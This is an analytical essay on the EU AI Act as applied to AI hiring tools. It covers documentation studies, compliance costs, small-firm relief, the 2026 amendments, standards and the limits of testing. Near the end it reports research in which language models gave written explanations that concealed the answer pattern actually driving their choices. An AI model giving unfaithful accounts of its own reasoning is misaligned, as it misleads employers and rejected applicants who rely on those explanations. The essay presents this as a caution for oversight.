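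Monitoring and oversight require an employer to understand its hiring tool, while storing logs and sending notices do not. Suppose 500 people apply and the tool recommends 20. A recruiter who reads only those 20 résumés may notice a bad recommendation but will never see a good applicant whom the tool rejected. If 24 of the 480 rejected applicants deserved an interview, reading 30 of the rejected résumés at random would give an 80% chance of finding at least one. An employer can have a trained overseer with full authority and still not know whether the tool rejects good applicants, if nobody reads any of the 480.

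A rejected applicant can often ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer can truthfully answer that the tool ranked the applicant 212th and that only the top 20 got interviews, but explaining why the tool ranked the applicant 212th is much harder.

### What readers learn from documentation

The closest existing equivalents of the Annex IV file are datasheets and model cards. Datasheets describe a dataset, and *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed them partly to help practitioners choose suitable data and avoid unwanted biases. American hospitals have had model cards in their health record software.

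Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a datasheet changes what engineers notice. She asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while spending about 25 minutes planning a face recognition system to identify repeat thieves in a chain of jewelry stores. All received 171 photographs, 89% of which appeared to show white people and 71% men. Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet.

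Seven of the 11 participants with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before Boyd asked any questions, compared with four of the 12 without one. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 22% of the time. The datasheet also contained part of the answer, which was that the photographs came from a source whose users were heavily white and male.

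By the end of Boyd's follow-up interviews, all 12 engineers without a datasheet had named an ethical problem, as had 10 of the 11 who had one. The remaining engineer had not read it. Most of the engineers therefore already knew enough to recognize a problem, so the datasheet probably served more as a reminder than as a lesson. Some of its technical details were also useful. One engineer read that every face was centered in its photograph and realized that security footage would be different.

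*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared two document formats. Its 235 participants wrote emails for or against two imaginary AI systems in a supermarket, each using a short illustrated card for one system and a full report with similar content for the other. Two of the researchers graded the emails out of five without knowing which document the writer had used.

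| Readers | Email quality with report | Email quality with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 AI developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The gains are large and too consistent to be chance. However, emails got high grades for discussing the system's risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which are also the main headings on the card, so readers could do well by repeating them. The systems were imaginary, so nobody could check whether readers of the card predicted a system's behavior better or made better decisions about it. Still, the result suggests that an employer may learn less from a long Annex IV file than from a good summary of it.

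Other evidence on readers is more limited. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an earlier finding that interactive model cards, which let readers explore a model's behavior, helped them understand the model better. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) tested a new card format on 23 practitioners, but measured how easy it was to use, not whether they chose better models.

### What writers learn

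If the Act improves understanding, the people who write the technical documentation should learn the most, because they have to find the information for it. Nobody seems to have tested developers' knowledge of a system before and after they documented it. Researchers have mostly studied what developers leave out of the documentation.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analyzed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 43% of the models had a card in October 2022, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers described what they had done more often than what could go wrong:

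| Section of the card | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A developer who left out a section may still have understood the model, since these cards were voluntary and the developer may not have had time to write more. But an earlier Hugging Face study found that developers considered the limitations and uses sections the hardest to write. Among the top 100 models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model was not for production use.

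Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote the cards, each of which took about 40 minutes and came to roughly 600 words. A skilled outsider can evidently produce a respectable card in less time than it would take to test a model thoroughly. After the researchers added the cards, weekly downloads rose 29% for one group of 16 models, while a control group did not change significantly. For the other 26 models, downloads rose about 2%, the same as in the control group. Even the larger increase shows only that a card can attract users, not that those users understood the model.

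Newer studies suggest that the gaps persist. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) found that almost all the cards it examined stated the model's intended uses, but fewer discussed its limitations, and none gave enough information to trace its data and development. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found some discussion of intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. This share is higher than the 39% in the earlier study, but the newer study counted more kinds of content.

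*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* comes closer to observing people learn. It studied 14 practitioners at one large technology company as they answered questions from a datasheet. They had trouble judging what an outsider would need to know, and they generally did not connect the questions with the ethical problems the questions were meant to bring out. Answering a question therefore did not reliably make them think about its purpose.

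Better questions might help developers understand their systems. Punzi and colleagues turned the Act's requirements into guiding questions intended to make developers reflect on their design, and *TechOps* (2025) offers templates refined after interviews with engineers, lawyers and auditors. Neither project has shown that developers who use its materials understand their systems better. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this by having half of a group of development teams work through the Annex IV headings while the other half spend the same time on ordinary testing. Researchers could then ask all the teams to predict how their tools would score 200 new applicants.

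### What compliance may cost

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment drew on a study by the think tank CEPS and other researchers, which estimated compliance costs for a hypothetical AI system that cost 170,000 euros to develop. Meeting the technical requirements would cost about 29,300 euros, or 17% of the development cost, and the requirements for accuracy and human oversight would account for more than half of that amount. A firm without a quality management system would also pay 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set one up and about 71,400 a year to maintain it.

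The Commission's headline cost estimates were much lower. It expected providers to pay 6,000 to 7,000 euros to meet the requirements and 3,000 to 7,500 for verification, and deployers to spend 5,000 to 8,000 a year on oversight. These estimates were lower partly because the Commission assumed firms would do some of the work anyway. That assumption also lowers the expected benefit, because a firm that would have tested its tool without the law pays little for compliance and learns little from it.

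Later in 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, estimated that a firm with annual revenue of 10 million euros could pay up to 400,000 euros to comply and lose 40% of its profit. Most of that cost was for a new quality management system. The CEPS researchers objected that many firms already have one.

Their figures show why the quality management system matters so much for small firms. Suppose a small provider with one ranking tool and a large provider with 20 high-risk systems each set up a quality management system at the lowest estimated cost and run it for five years.

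| Cost over five years | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €550,000 | €550,000 |
| Technical requirements | €29,000 | €586,000 |
| Total per AI system | €579,000 | €57,000 |

If the small provider earns 2 million euros a year, compliance costs almost 6% of its revenue. The gap between small and large firms may be smaller than estimated, because a large organization needs a more elaborate quality management system, or larger, because many large firms already have a system they can extend. The difference does not depend on how well either firm understands its products.

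All these figures are forecasts made before the EU agreed on the final text and before general-purpose models were widely used. Those models may make a tool cheaper to build but harder to test and document.

### Relief for smaller firms

The 2026 amendments extend much of the Act's relief for small and medium-sized firms to small mid-caps. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, defines these as firms with fewer than 750 employees and either revenue of up to 150 million euros or assets of up to 129 million. These limits are lower than those in the package that relaxes GDPR record-keeping, so a firm with 900 employees could get relief under the GDPR but not under the AI Act.

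Small and medium-sized firms and small mid-caps may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies may also simplify parts of their quality management system, which previously only the very smallest could do. Small mid-caps don't get this option, but the Act lets every provider adapt its quality management to its size. Both groups also face lower maximum fines, because the cap is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of revenue. A small mid-cap with revenue of 100 million euros faces a fine of at most 3 million euros for breaking the high-risk rules.

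As written, most of these changes reduce paperwork but keep the substantive requirements. A small provider must still manage risks, examine its data, test the tool and make oversight possible. The amended text also requires every provider to keep the "degree of rigour" needed for compliance. The Commission estimated in November 2025 that such simplifications would save at least 225 million euros a year.

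The relief's effect on understanding will depend on what the Commission's form requires. The form could drop the description of the provider's organization but keep the test results for different groups of applicants. Replacing those results with a box to tick would save the provider some writing but also remove a reason to run the tests. The relief for quality management is probably more valuable to small firms, since it reduces their largest fixed cost.

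### The delay and the literacy duty

The European Union postponed the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The law firm Cooley notes that firms would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. A large firm could have paid consultants to guess what regulators would want and then rewrite its compliance documents, while a small firm might have had to leave the market. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause. Companies of that size have ample staff and money for compliance, so they evidently did not see the Act mainly as protection from small rivals.

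Civil liberties groups such as European Digital Rights opposed the amendments, arguing that they weakened protections. The delay leaves job applicants without the Act's safeguards against bad rankings for 16 more months. It also rewards providers that put off preparing, while those ready by August 2026 paid earlier for work their competitors could postpone. Steptoe's summary *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the core requirements remain, so early preparers' work is not wasted.

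The exemption for tools already on the market is a more lasting problem. If a provider sells even one copy of a ranking tool before December 2, 2027, it can keep selling that version without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Tools for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The provider therefore has a reason to launch early. If it discovers a serious fault in 2028, it also has a reason to avoid the redesign that would fix it, because a significant change would make all the requirements apply. German banks may have had a similar problem with credit models that were hard to change once approved.

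The amendments also weakened the Act's only general duty about what people know. Since February 2025, the Act had required all providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual." Article 4 still places a duty on organizations, although Cooley describes the duty as shifting toward support from the Commission and member states.

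The EU relaxed the duty on the grounds that a strict obligation did not suit every organization and especially burdened smaller ones. This is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements. The old duty also set no test, so an employer could probably have satisfied it with a short video. But it let an authority ask whether staff knew enough, and now the authority can ask only whether the employer did something to help them learn. A separate duty, which has not yet begun, will still require recruiters who oversee a high-risk tool to have suitable competence and training.

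### Standards and ISO/IEC 42001

The Act leaves many details to harmonized European standards. A provider that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the matching legal requirements unless they find evidence otherwise. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their draft standard on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. The 2026 amendments instruct the Commission to request further standards covering both the Act and product safety law.

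Many companies have turned to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. It requires an organization to set a policy and goals, assess its risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. A private certification body then checks whether the organization does these things. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches parts of the Annex IV file to clauses of this standard, so a certified provider should already have some of the material.

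The certificate does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act. It covers the organization's management, while the Act's requirements apply to each high-risk system. The organization can also largely set its own goals and decide which risks to accept, but the Act requires it to protect applicants' fundamental rights. An auditor can confirm that a provider has a procedure for testing its ranking tool without finding out whether the tool ranks people well.

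No study seems to have compared certified organizations with similar uncertified ones on the accuracy or safety of their AI. The studies of workplace safety certificates could use injury counts, but a comparable study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need something like the error rates of certified and uncertified firms' tools on the same cases.

### Building on a general-purpose model

An employer that builds its own ranking tool on a general-purpose model, one trained for many different tasks, becomes a provider as well as a deployer and takes on both sets of duties. The same can happen if it adapts an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants. American bank supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance, but the EU holds the firm that builds a high-risk tool responsible even if another company trained the underlying model.

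Punzi and colleagues chose this case because it is the hardest for compliance. The employer may lack information because the developer keeps it secret or because nobody has it, and law can do much more about the first problem than the second.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give firms that build on those models enough documentation for a "good understanding" of their capabilities and limits. The required minimum includes intended tasks, architecture, input formats and training data, but not test results or known failures. A provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaking the agreement requirement. They also specify that if someone else turns a system into a high-risk one, the system's original maker must disclose known limitations and failure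 modes and allow access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly stated that customers may not make this change.

Even a completely open developer could not explain everything. Boyd notes that many machine-learning techniques produce algorithms that their builders cannot interpret. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that developers did not know precisely why a model chose particular words or made a particular mistake. Anthropic had announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification three months earlier, which is consistent with his statement because a company can manage its work carefully and still be unable to explain its product.

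Documents and experiments can help the employer with all four parts of understanding, but only up to a point:

| Ability | What the employer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Error rates on past applicants | Errors on kinds of applicants nobody has tested |
| Tracing | The model version, instructions, résumé and score | How the model turned the résumé into that score |
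| Limits | Failures that testers have found | Whether the list is complete |
| Repair | Whether a change fixed the fault in tests | Whether it caused a fault elsewhere |

Paired tests are especially useful. The employer could take 1,000 résumés, add a two-year career break to a copy of each, and score both versions. If the break lowers the average score by six points, the employer has found an important fault in the tool without knowing its cause. It could then tell the model to ignore gaps between jobs and run the test again. The model's developer may not know about this fault because it never tested the model on the employer's applicants, so the employer can understand the system better than the developer in this respect.

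Testing can't prove that a failure never happens. If a hiring tool makes no serious errors on 1,000 representative résumés, its true error rate could still be about three in 1,000, because a tool with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of making no errors in the test. At that rate, it would make about 3,000 serious errors a year if it processed a million applications. The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble the test cases, which may stop being true once applicants learn to write résumés for the model.

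The employer could ask the model to explain a score, but the answer may be wrong. In 2023, Miles Turpin and other researchers gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often, but their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, and newer ones may give more accurate explanations. The employer should still check an explanation before giving it to a rejected applicant, for example by changing the factor the model named and seeing whether the score changes.

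The developer of a hosted model can replace it, so test results from March may not describe the version that scores applicants in June, even if the employer has changed nothing. The employer can ask for a fixed version and repeat its tests before accepting a new one. An inspector could quickly check whether the employer tested the version in use by comparing the version number in the latest test report with the one in last week's logs.
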